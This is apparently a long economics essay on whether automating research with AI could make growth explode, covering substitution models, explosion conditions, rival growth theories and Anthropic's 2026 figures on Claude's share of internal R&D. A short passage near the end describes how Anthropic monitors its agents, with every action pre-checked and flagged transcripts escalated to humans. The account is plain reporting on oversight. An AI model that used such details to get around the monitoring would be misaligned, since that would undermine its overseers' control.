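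Bayesian Investor argues that sigma will stop mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link. This also holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, where full automation makes growth explode at any sigma. They disagree about when this will happen. Bayesian Investor reads the slow calibration as putting human-level general labor in the 2040s or later, rather than around 2030. If machines took over the remaining 19 percent of tasks within a few years, the economy would look like Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, and a theta estimated from the past would be useless.

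The evidence for such a break is mostly about cognitive work. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing a steady increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical tasks. The post argues that robots' software can now learn roughly as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing, while the hardware needs only ordinary engineering. The two papers it cites on robot dexterity show that progress is possible, but not that robots will soon be cheaper than people at cleaning hotel rooms or repairing pipes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task is not automated while a robot costs more than a worker, even if the robot can do it.

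The historical data can't refute the prediction either. As Bayesian Investor points out, they end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they miss nearly all of the recent progress in AI. They do cover the spread of personal computers and the early internet. If the estimates are right, theta rose only from 1.6 to 1.9 percent a year during that time, so one very versatile technology did not speed up automation much across the economy. But a computer needs a programmer for each new kind of task, and a system that can learn new tasks by itself might speed up automation more.

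Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but sees nothing specific to AI in it. Fitting it to more than 40 years of data shows what to expect if those years continue, without giving extra weight to the last three to five. Coey wrote this in March 2026, shortly before version 0.4 came out with its computer setting. That setting partly answers the criticism by assuming a sharp break with the past for most of the economy, but it is still extrapolated from one industry between 1987 and 2017. Jones and Tonetti regard their two settings as extremes and expect the future to be a mix of both. Bayesian Investor considers even the faster one too slow.

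Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every machine by the same percentage. Discoveries about AI therefore can't speed up AI research in particular, and firms can't direct research toward their bottlenecks. Directed research could raise theta a great deal. Automation is slow in the model because machines' productivity falls steeply from one task to the next. If researchers concentrated on the next tasks to be automated, machines might improve faster at those tasks than on average, and theta would be higher for the same total research. But firms have always had reasons to work on their bottlenecks, so the measured rates already include any gains from that work.

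Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, with their own investment. In the model, growth is held back mainly by slow growth in the number of people, whereas firms could copy digital workers as fast as they could supply them with computing power. Yet in Jones and Tonetti's terms, a task that a digital worker does is an automated task. Adding digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that existing machines can't do cheaply, or if their number could grow faster than ordinary capital. The first possibility is again a claim about how fast m will fall. The second would relieve a shortage of machines but wouldn't help with tasks that still require people.

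Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than building them.

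## When automating part of research makes growth explode

Most results so far assume a sigma below 1, so the tasks that people still do limit research no matter how many machines there are. That limit disappears at a sigma of 1 or more. A single rise in the automated share can then permanently speed up growth, and under some conditions growth explodes even though people still do most of the research.

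### When people stop being a weak link

At sigma = 1, the formula for research effort turns into a product, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Leaving out a constant, it is

E = K^b × S^(1 − b)

The automated share b is now the exponent on machines. If machines do 30 percent of the tasks, 10 percent more machines raise research effort by about 3 percent, however many machines there already are.

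If people produce all goods and machines come out of output, the number of machines again grows at g + n in the long run, where g is the growth rate of ideas. Research effort then grows at b × g + n, and since ideas grow r times as fast as effort,

g = r × n / (1 − r × b)

With r = 1/3 and population growth of 1 percent, a one-off rise in b from zero to one half lifts long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.4 percent a year. If sigma is below 1, the same rise has no effect on long-run growth. Full automation gives 0.5 percent, the limit set by the scarcity of machines. These effects are small because r is low. With r = 2, long-run growth is 2 percent without automation, 4 percent if machines do a quarter of the tasks and 10 percent if they do 40 percent. At 50 percent the denominator reaches zero, and above that no constant growth rate solves the equation.

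If sigma is above 1, research can do without the human tasks. Effort eventually grows as fast as the number of machines, even if b never changes. Aghion and colleagues write that growth then explodes under fairly general conditions, which is one reason they treat a sigma below 1 as the natural case. But if people produce all the goods, r still has to be above 1 for growth to explode. At r = 1/3, growth would again settle at 0.5 percent.

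### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways growth can explode. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Type I occurs if machines do all the work of producing goods while ideas keep improving at a steady rate. Output is then A × K, where A is what a machine produces in a year relative to its value, and

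growth of output = growth of A + investment rate × A − depreciation rate

Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output, and its machines initially produce 35 percent of their value a year and lose 5 percent to wear. If A grows by 2 percent a year, output at first grows by 2 + 7 − 5 = 4 percent a year. After 35 years, A has doubled and growth is 11 percent. After 70 years, growth is 25 percent.

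Type II can occur if machines do all the research. With lambda at 1, new ideas per year are then K × A^phi. Because ideas raise output and output pays for machines, K rises with A. In the simplest version, K equals A, so the growth rate of ideas is A^phi. With phi = 0.5, each doubling of the stock of ideas raises the growth rate by 41 percent, so the next doubling takes 71 percent as long. If growth starts at 2 percent, the first four doublings take about 29, 21, 15 and 10 years, and the stock of ideas becomes infinite after exactly 100 years.

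Letting machines accumulate separately doesn't change the conclusion. If machines never wear out, the growth rate of ideas times the growth rate of machines is proportional to A^phi. Ideas eventually grow faster than machines, so the growth rate of ideas must rise at least as fast as A^(phi/2), which is enough for a Type II explosion. The condition is that phi is above zero or, if researchers duplicate each other's work, that r is above 1.

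In the 100-year example, the 21st doubling takes ten days and the 41st takes 15 minutes. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop (the "generation time") rapidly approaches zero. If training a model or building a chip factory always takes some minimum time, growth could still be faster than exponential, but a Type II explosion would be impossible. Ord therefore considers such explosions harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. In practice, a Type II result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

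### An explosion with people still doing research

Full automation is not necessary for a Type II explosion if sigma is 1. Aghion and colleagues show this in an economy that automates part of research and part of production, with constant numbers of researchers and workers. If a is the automated share of tasks in production,

output = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

new ideas per year = A^phi × (K^b × S^(1 − b))^lambda

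Growth explodes if

r × b / (1 − a) > 1

The chapter also lets ideas affect output more or less than one for one, which adds a factor to the left side of the condition. The condition comes from a feedback loop. Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. This raises output by 1 percent directly, and by 1/(1 − a) percent in total once the economy has built the machines that the extra output pays for. The number of machines rises by this total percentage too. Research effort rises by b times that percentage, and the stock of ideas by r times the increase in research effort. If this new increase in ideas is more than the original 1 percent, each round of the loop is larger than the one before.

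In an example from the chapter, machines do half the tasks in both sectors and phi is 0.5. If lambda is 1, r is 2, the left side of the condition is also 2, and growth explodes. If r were 1/3, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both sectors for growth to explode.

Trammell found an error in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct proof, so the result stands. Jones (2026) later presented a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*. Jones had long used the problem as a private test of AI models.

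The condition is easy to check if machines never wear out. Leaving out constants, the economy adds A × K^a machines and A^phi × K^(b × lambda) ideas a year. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of new ideas per new machine. Adding these up over time shows that A^(2 − phi) ends up proportional to K^(1 − a + b × lambda). With this in place of A, the equation for machines becomes

new machines per year = K^p, where p = a + (1 − a + b × lambda)/(2 − phi)

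K reaches infinity at a finite date if p is above 1. Rearranging p > 1 gives b × lambda > (1 − a) × (1 − phi), the condition above.

### Loops between software, hardware and output

The value of 1/3 for r describes the whole economy, but research that improves AI itself could have much higher returns. *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models three kinds of research: research that improves AI software, research that improves the quality of computer chips, and general research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy. AI labor equals software quality times chip quality times the number of chips. AI does a fixed share of the tasks people would otherwise do in each kind of research and in the production of goods, and sigma is 1 throughout.

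All the feedback loops run through the amount of AI labor. If it rises by 1 percent, software research effort rises by b_software percent, where b_software is the automated share of that research, and software quality eventually rises by r_software times as much. Chip quality rises in the same way. Output rises by b_goods percent because AI also produces goods, and by another r_general × b_general / (labor's share of income) percent because of new general ideas, after allowing for the extra capital that higher output pays for. Higher output in turn buys more chips. Software quality, chip quality and the number of chips all multiply AI labor, so the effects add up, and growth explodes if

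r_software × b_software + r_hardware × b_hardware + r_general × b_general / (labor's share) + b_goods > 1

Without the software and hardware terms, this is the condition of Aghion and colleagues in a different form.

Some of these loops already operate. AlphaChip, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has helped lay out every generation of the company's AI chips since 2020. But the loop would be weak in an economy with today's capital shares, a single research sector and no further automation. Davidson and colleagues put capital's share at 40 percent in production and 10 percent in research, which gives the loop about a twentieth of the strength an explosion requires.

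For the main calibration, they set lambda to 1, so each r is simply 1/(1 − phi). Their values for 1 − phi, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, are about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. With a labor share of 0.6, the condition becomes

1 × b_software + 5 × b_hardware + 0.53 × b_general + b_goods > 1

If AI automates the same share everywhere, the weights add up to about 7.5, and growth explodes once that share exceeds 1/7.5, or about 13 percent. The paper gives these thresholds for different combinations.

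| What AI automates, to the same degree | Automated share above which growth explodes |
|---|---|
| Software research only | About 100 percent |
| Hardware research only | 20 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 17 percent |
| Software research and goods production | 50 percent |
| Hardware research and goods production | 17 percent |
| Software, hardware and goods production | 14 percent |
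| All three kinds of research and goods production | 13 percent |

If an input in fixed supply, such as land, accounts for 10 percent of output, the last threshold rises only to 14 percent. By the paper's calculation, automating 8 percent in all four sectors would already double long-run growth. Each further percentage point has a larger effect than the one before, because the loops reinforce each other.

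Automation at a constant theta would soon pass these thresholds. If AI starts from zero and takes over 2 percent of the remaining tasks in every sector each year, it reaches 13 percent of tasks in about seven years. The thresholds determine whether growth eventually explodes, but Davidson and colleagues stress that radical changes in growth could come much later. They note that even today's 2 percent growth is part of an acceleration over all of human history.

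In the April 2026 version, Davidson and colleagues add a simulation based on trends in AI progress. In that simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. With the January weights, this combination gives a total of 1.33, well above the threshold. Software accounts for 1 of the 1.33, so the value of r for software matters a great deal.

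### How fast returns diminish in software and hardware

With equal automation in all four sectors, hardware research supplies two thirds of the total. Its r of 5 comes from the history of Moore's law, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that physics may not allow transistors to keep shrinking as they have. If r for hardware fell to 1, the threshold would rise from 13 to 28 percent, which is still low, so the model doesn't depend entirely on Moore's law. They also use the economy-wide r for general research, but that estimate already includes past progress in software and hardware, so the model counts some progress twice.

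The returns to software research are harder to estimate. The slides for *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) list an r of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software. If AI research resembles work on Stockfish, automating all of it would not by itself cause an explosion, but if it resembles work on the other software, automating 77 percent would be enough. The January paper also mentions a direct estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 for leading AI companies but favors the lower figures, because the calculation assumes balanced growth and the AI industry is booming.

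Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate r for AI software from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. They list other estimates of efficiency growth, from a factor of 1.5 a year for small models to a factor of 10 for the whole training process. With the same growth in inputs, r would range from 0.4 to 2.1.

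Even if r is above 1, growth may accelerate slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers full automation with a fixed amount of computing power. If better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(lambda − (1 − phi)), where A now stands for software quality. With an exponent of 0.39, software quality must double about 8.5 times for its growth rate to rise tenfold.

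Software can also have weak links. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two necessary parts, where total compute is the sum of what each part uses. If AI reduces the compute needed for only one part, total efficiency rises quickly at first and then stalls, because the other part eventually uses nearly all the compute. This works like the house move example, with a sigma of one half. Such a process can produce a growth spurt that looks self-sustaining in the data for a while. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the software loop is not self-sustaining at present. To sustain itself, the loop would need each additional point on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The actual figure is at most about 9 percent, though it is rising.

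### How much depends on sigma

Davidson and colleagues call a sigma of 1 a "strong assumption" and their thresholds "strikingly low". They consider how easily tasks substitute for one another to be one of the most important topics for further research. At sigma = 1, rapid progress on a few tasks can raise the whole sector's output without limit, which is why automating 13 percent is enough to make growth explode.

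If sigma is below 1, the same path of automation does not make growth explode in year seven or any later year. When sigma is 0.5 and machines take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, effective research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year plus population growth. With r = 1/3, population growth of 1 percent and abundant machines, the growth of ideas approaches 1.7 percent a year while m shrinks toward zero. A higher r would make growth faster, but still balanced. If automation stopped at 13 percent of tasks, the stock of ideas would end up about 10 percent higher than without automation and then grow at its old rate.

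The table shows how far automation can raise research effort when machines do 13 percent of the tasks and their number is unlimited.

| sigma | Highest possible research effort, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| 0.61 | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 4 times |
| 0.99 | About 1.1 million times |
| 1 | No limit |

A sigma of 0.99 thus has almost the same effect as a sigma of 1 until research effort has grown enormously. Even if sigma is slightly below 1, the thresholds could therefore help predict when a long but temporary acceleration begins. Davidson and colleagues interpret them in roughly this way. They consider substitution a reasonable approximation in the short run, since AI already does some programming in place of people, but they expect bottlenecks later. For example, AI might design and test chips while people still had to run the physical experiments.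 This interpretation fails at a sigma of 0.5 or 0.6, because the tasks people still do limit research from the start.

Most of the evidence points to values of sigma well below 1. In the production of goods, a sigma of 1 would make capital's share of income equal to the automated share of tasks, but in American private business capital's share has risen far less than the automated share since 1950. This makes a sigma of 1 hard to defend unless new tasks for people also held down capital's share. In research, the estimate of about 0.5 comes from collaborations between people and may not apply to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well researchers and computing power for experiments substitute for each other in AI research, and they describe it as inconclusive. Nobody seems to have measured directly how well AI's work on one research task makes up for a shortage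 of human work on another.

Energy could still constrain output even after machines do every task. Aghion and colleagues point out that power plants have become only modestly more efficient and that the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. If sigma is below 1 and energy is essential, an AI that is infinitely good at every cognitive task would make output infinite only if it also found ways to improve the physical tasks without limit.

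In 2023, the debate about explosive growth, usually meaning growth about ten times as fast as today's, already covered many of these obstacles. Economists asked how quickly land, energy and capital could accumulate, what superhuman abilities would be worth, and how fast automation could proceed. Since then, they have worked out how software, hardware and output reinforce each other, and have roughly estimated the returns to software research. The question of automation's speed has become more important, because fast enough automation can cause an explosion even when sigma is below 1. The April version by Davidson and colleagues also reaches this conclusion.

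Tadepalli separates two effects of better AI software that simpler models combine. Software can become more efficient, doing more work on automated tasks with the same computing power, or more capable, doing a larger share of the tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that more AI labor could always make up for a lack of capability, because enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper.

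Both effects are necessary for an explosion when sigma is below 1 and computing power and human labor are fixed. If 1 percent better software makes machines 1 percent more productive and lets them take over v percent of the remaining tasks, the limit that machines set on research effort rises by 1 percent and the limit that people set rises by v/(1 − sigma) percent. An explosion requires the smaller of these increases, multiplied by r, to exceed 1 percent. With r = 1.3 and sigma = 0.61, v must be above 0.3, so each doubling of software quality has to let machines take over about a fifth of the research tasks people still do. Theta would then rise with the growth of software instead of staying constant. METR finds that the length of the software and research tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, but v cannot be inferred from this because it is unclear how task length translates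 into a share of research tasks.

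## The same automation in other theories of growth

The constant-share result depends on Jones's assumption that phi is below 1. Some economists reject that assumption, and in their models the same automation can accelerate growth, leave it almost unchanged or slow it down. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell worries that work on AI has relied too heavily on Jones's theory, partly because Jones also happens to be interested in AI.

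### If ideas don't get harder to find

In Romer's model phi equals 1, so with lambda at 1 the growth rate of ideas is proportional to research effort. In the earlier example with a constant number of researchers, automating 0.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year makes effective effort grow by 1 percent a year, so the growth rate of ideas also grows by 1 percent a year. Starting at 2 percent, it reaches 4 percent after 70 years and 8 percent after 140. By then the stock of ideas is about 450 times its initial size, compared with 16 times at a steady 2 percent. This acceleration is a Type I explosion. Machines don't become scarce, because they accumulate as fast as ideas do.

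Growth can speed up a lot even if phi isn't exactly 1. The table shows the growth rate of ideas, starting at 2 percent, if effective effort grows by 1 percent a year.

| phi | After 70 years | After 140 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 percent | 8.1 percent | Rises forever |
| 0.9 | 3.3 percent | 5.0 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 2 percent |
| −2 | 0.6 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.3 percent |

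The model in the first row implies that growth should have accelerated in the past, which it did not. Jones rejected Romer's model for the same reason. Since the late 1990s, a second generation of models has tried to explain the lack of acceleration without making long-run growth depend on population growth.

### More researchers, more products

Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products, and each product improves at a steady rate. If the population doubles, there are 200 researchers, but the larger market can also support 20 products. Each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate. The number of products grows because each entrepreneur wants a monopoly on a new product to recover the cost of inventing it. People benefit from the greater variety, so population growth adds a little to economic growth, but the economy keeps growing even if the population is constant.

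In their simplest form, these models conflict with Bloom and colleagues' finding that individual products get harder to improve. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) removes the conflict by letting firms run out of ideas. For example, makers of film cameras improved them until little was left to improve, and then digital cameras allowed a new round of progress. In the model, a firm improves its product until a random shock ends its progress. The product then falls behind and disappears, and newcomers replace it with products that start at 87 percent of the current average quality.

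With US data on business establishments, the model attributes 0.33 percentage points of a 2 percent growth rate to variety and the rest to quality. If population growth fell from 1 percent to zero, economic growth would fall only to 1.78 percent, whereas in Jones's theory it would eventually fall to zero. If the newer model is right, sustaining growth hardly requires a substitute for a growing research workforce.

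Automation could still change the growth rate, depending on which kind of research it makes cheaper. In the model, the speed at which firms improve their products is proportional to the cost of inventing a new product divided by the cost of improving an existing one. A 10 percent subsidy for improving products therefore raises long-run growth by almost 0.5 percentage points. The same subsidy for inventing new products lowers growth by about 0.4 percentage points, because more firms enter and each has less to gain from improving its product.

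Automation that cuts these costs should work the same way. If it cuts both at the same rate, their ratio stays constant and the number of products grows faster. If both costs fall 1 percent a year, growth would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, as much as it does with 1 percent population growth. If automation halves only the cost of improving products, the published formula implies that growth would rise from 2 to about 6 percent. Constant-share automation of that work alone would keep raising growth until growth reached some other limit.

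### The case for fewer products

Trammell raises a more basic objection to this family of models in *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* (2025). If spreading researchers over many products holds growth back, society could speed up growth by having fewer products.

Suppose every product improves by 2 percent a year, and a country drops half of its products and moves their researchers to the others. With the substitutability between products that Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues assume, the loss of variety causes a one-time reduction of about 21 percent in the value of consumption. The remaining products now improve by 4 percent a year, so consumption returns to its old path after about 12 years and rises further above it every year after that. The country could then halve the number of products again. Taken literally, most of these models imply that a country could reach infinite output in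 as little time as one likes by shrinking its range of products fast enough.

Real products are not infinitely divisible, and researchers can't switch fields overnight, but even a slow and partial version would be hugely valuable. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that a permanent return to the product variety of early modern times would be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in the level of output. Any country, or even a large firm, could have tried something like this, so it is hard to believe that everyone overlooked it.

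Trammell sees two ways to keep the theory. One is to accept that the economy has been this wasteful, with entrepreneurs duplicating existing work because each needs a patent. Growth could then become extremely fast if automated researchers coordinated well enough to work on fewer products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers generations ago. The share of tasks they had taken over would matter much less than what they worked on. The other is to assume that additional research on the same product soon becomes almost useless, which Trammell finds much more plausible.

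The economist Alwyn Young assumed this in 1998, in one of the first models of the family. In his model, progress on a product depends roughly on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. If going from 100 to 10,000 researchers speeds up progress by some amount, speeding it up by the same amount again requires 100 million researchers. With effective effort growing by 1 percent a year, the first step would take about 460 years and the second about 920, so automation at a constant rate would barely affect growth. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls returns that diminish this severely "empirically questionable". It also objects that they come close to assuming what the theory should explain, which is why more researchers have not led to faster growth.

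### When experiments have to wait for each other

A less extreme assumption is that progress on each product has a maximum speed. A plant breeder has to wait for one generation to grow before choosing the parents of the next. Suppose each round takes a year, of which half is growing time and half is work that more research effort can shorten. Then

time per round = 0.5 + 0.5 / effort

with today's effort set to 1. If the crop improves by 2 percent per round, doubling effort raises progress from 2 to 2.7 percent a year, quadrupling it gives 3.2 percent, and no amount of effort gives more than 4 percent. If automation raises effective effort by 1 percent a year, those two steps take 70 years each. Automating everything at once would bring progress close to 4 percent almost immediately, but not past it.

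Trammell and Korinek describe the general case, in which growth rises with research effort but approaches an upper limit. Trammell thinks this limit is reasonable because probably no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues added a maximum speed to their model, set high enough not to affect their results, after Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem of excess variety. Automating product improvement could eventually bring the model to that maximum.

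Even with this limit, steady progress in research would cause a Type I explosion if machines could also do all the work of production, though Trammell notes that growth might rise slowly.

A limit on useful effort slows growth more if ideas also get harder to find. The number of new ideas per year is then at most some constant times A^phi. With phi below 1, growth declines just as it does with a constant research workforce, and further automation can't prevent it. The constant-share result therefore holds only if additional effort remains useful no matter how much there already is.

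Better technology might also raise the limit, for example if a simulation replaced a season in the field. Trammell and Korinek allow for this but say one can only speculate about how fast the limit would rise. If effort is so plentiful that growth always runs at its limit, the path of growth depends on that speed. If each doubling of the stock of ideas adds the same number of percentage points to the limit, growth explodes in the Type I sense. If each doubling instead raises the limit by the same percentage, however small, the stock of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date.

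### Innovations that replace each other too quickly

Automation could also weaken the incentive to do research. In theories of creative destruction, an innovator earns a profit only until somebody else invents something better. The appendix to the chapter by Aghion and colleagues contains a model in which innovation has two steps. First a general-purpose technology such as electricity appears, and then people have to invent a product that uses it. AI speeds up only the first step.

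While everyone waits for the next technology, all workers are in production and the latest innovator has no challengers. Once the technology arrives, some workers switch to research, and whoever succeeds first replaces the old innovator. A shorter wait means the economy spends less time with nothing to research, but it also gives a new innovator less time before rivals start work, so fewer people find research worth doing.

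The chapter gives no numbers, so the following example assumes that each innovation raises productivity by 20 percent, the interest rate is 5 percent, and an innovator's profit equals a quarter of its wage bill. If everyone did research, a new product would take two years on average.

| Average wait for the next technology | Workers in research once it arrives | Average time to invent the product | Long-run growth |
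|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 88 percent | 2.3 years | 0.82 percent |
| 10 years | 54 percent | 3.7 years | 1.33 percent |
| 5 years | 29 percent | 6.9 years | 1.53 percent |
| 2 years | 20 percent | 10.2 years | 1.50 percent |
| 1 year | 17 percent | 11.5 years | 1.46 percent |
| None | 15 percent | 13.0 years | 1.40 percent |

Faster automation at first raises growth a lot. Once the wait for automation is down to about five years, shortening it further reduces growth slightly, because the extra time people spend inventing each product exceeds the time saved by the shorter wait.

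The model supports the claim that automating one step can reduce growth, but not Aghion and colleagues' stronger claim that people stop doing research and growth ends as the wait approaches zero. Without a wait, the model becomes the ordinary model of creative destruction from the first part of the same appendix, in which people continue to do research. If they stopped, an innovator would never face a rival and would earn profits forever, which would make research extremely attractive.

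That claim depends on the second step staying fully human. Aghion and colleagues remark that growth could explode again if machines took over that step too. Gradual automation would also raise growth. In the example without a wait, doubling each researcher's productivity raises growth from 1.4 to 3.5 percent. Innovators then lose their monopolies sooner, but each innovation takes less labor. If automation kept raising researchers' productivity at a constant rate, growth would keep accelerating, as in Romer's model.

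Trammell and Korinek are more pessimistic about creative destruction in general. They point out that in many of these models, capital already does all the research, yet growth still isn't explosive because firms won't pay for innovations that will soon be obsolete. This limit on growth depends on the cost of an innovation relative to the profit it earns. Suppose an innovation costs as much as its owner earns in ten years. Ignoring interest, firms will pay for it only if they expect to stay ahead for ten years. If each innovation is a 20 percent improvement, growth can then be at most about 1.8 percent a year. Automation doesn't change this limit if it only supplies more research at the same relative cost, but it doubles the limit if it halves that cost.

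*Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (Trammell, 2023), a review of the chapter, adds that stealing ideas could face bottlenecks too. Replacing a rival's product may require building a factory or winning over customers, and if machines are slow at those tasks, they will also be slow to destroy the innovator's profits. Governments can also pay for research directly, so that it no longer depends on how long a monopoly lasts.

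### What evidence could separate the theories

The data of Bloom and colleagues can't distinguish between these theories, partly because they measure only r, the ratio of lambda to 1 − phi. As Trammell and Korinek point out, lambda and 1 − phi could both be high or both be very low. If r is 1/3, lambda could be 1 and 1 − phi could be 3, so that ideas get much harder to find. Or lambda could be 0.03 and 1 − phi could be 0.09, so that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way. Both cases are compatible with growing research effort and steady growth.

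The two cases differ when research effort changes abruptly. If growth is 1 percent and effort doubles, growth jumps to 2 percent in the first case but only to 1.02 percent in the second. If effort instead stops growing, growth falls to 0.25 percent after a century in the first case but only to 0.92 percent in the second. The long-run response to constant-share automation is the same in both cases, but in the second it would take thousands of years. Economists could therefore learn more from a large, sudden change in effort within one field than from another long series in which effort and technology both grow smoothly.

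Product turnover is the other gap in the evidence. To test it, economists would have to follow whole groups of products, including new ones, and check whether research effort per product stays constant while quality keeps improving. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues cite findings that the number of American firms has grown in line with the population and that the number of research workers per firm has been roughly stable. Together, these findings seem hard to reconcile with Jones's report that the share of US workers in research tripled. Firms are also an imperfect stand-in for products.

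Their model also requires newcomers to start at a constant fraction of the current average quality. Without this assumption, quality would eventually stop improving, and growth would again depend on population. They cite evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did. This suggests that newcomers improve over time, but they could still fall further and further behind the average.

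Research subsidies offer another test. A permanent subsidy changes growth permanently in this model, but changes only the level of income in Jones's. But Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues concede that these effects are very hard to tell apart when economies adjust slowly. They suggest looking at individual firms instead, because their model also predicts how a firm's sales and employment change with age and how subsidies affect the mix of old and young firms.

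## AI laboratories as a test case

AI research may be going through the kind of sudden change in effort that could help distinguish between theories of growth. AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyze results, and in 2026 some began publishing figures on how much of this work the systems do. These figures are the closest available measurements of automation in research, though they don't measure b or theta directly.

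### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how the company oversees its AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and divides its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the lowest level. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated that kind of task was.

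The grades run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. They come from Epoch AI, whose own list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* has more than sixty tasks in six categories. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

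So a person still supervises everything in the 26 percent. The company's routine checks for dangerous behavior by its agents, by contrast, are mostly automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time. A monitoring system checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged for a second look each week, about 50 reached a human. These checks don't assess whether an experiment was worth running, which is the kind of supervision that takes up a researcher's time.

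### Why 26 percent is not the automated share

In the model, b is the share of equally important tasks that machines can do without people. No work has reached AL5, so by this strict definition Claude contributes nothing to b at Anthropic. A looser definition would count a task as automated once it takes people little time. Some of the 26 percent surely qualifies under that definition, but the index doesn't record supervision time.

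Another problem is that the list of tasks dates from July 2026, when agents were already in use, so it may include tasks that were not worth doing without them. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objects to measures like "fraction of work done by AIs" because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks, all done by people, and agents make another 35 cheap enough to be worth doing. AI's share of the work is now 35/135, or 26 percent, although no researcher has been freed for anything else. Jones and Tonetti avoided this problem by using only tasks that existed throughout the period they studied.

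The index may also jump when the underlying change is gradual. Roughly two thirds of the work is at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading, so a modest improvement in the models could move much of it to that level at once. Another limitation is that Claude is grading itself. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would help address this.

Claude's share of the company's code is much higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports 80 percent, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports over 90 percent. If b were equal to that 90 percent, research effort would be a hundred times its level without automation, given sigma = 0.5 and unlimited machines. The actual increase has been far smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early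 Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code it merged, and that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

One reason for the gap is that somebody has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it. The Next Web reports that human review became the constraint once Claude was writing most of the code. Another reason, which the AI safety organization Redwood Research gave in October 2025, is that AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

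### Putting the figures into the model anyway

If Anthropic's percentages were shares of tasks, the human share m would have fallen from 0.99 to 0.74 in six months. With a constant number of researchers, each remaining task would have 0.99/0.74 = 1.34 times as many people. In the model, with sigma = 0.5 and unlimited computing, effective research effort would grow by a factor of 1.34 squared, an increase of about 79 percent. The increase would be 52 percent with a sigma of 0.3 and 111 percent with a sigma of 0.61.

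The implied automation rate is ln(0.99/0.74)/0.5, or 58 percent a year, about 34 times the historical rate for American private business. At that pace the human share would halve every 14 months.

Unlimited computing is a tolerable assumption for the agents' own work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. If one agent workday did as much as one researcher's day, and machines did 26 percent of the tasks, research effort would be only 2 percent below its ceiling with unlimited computing. The assumption is harder to defend for the computing used in experiments.

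Two observations cannot show that theta is constant, because any two fit a constant theta and many other paths equally well. The table extends three of these paths from the same two figures.

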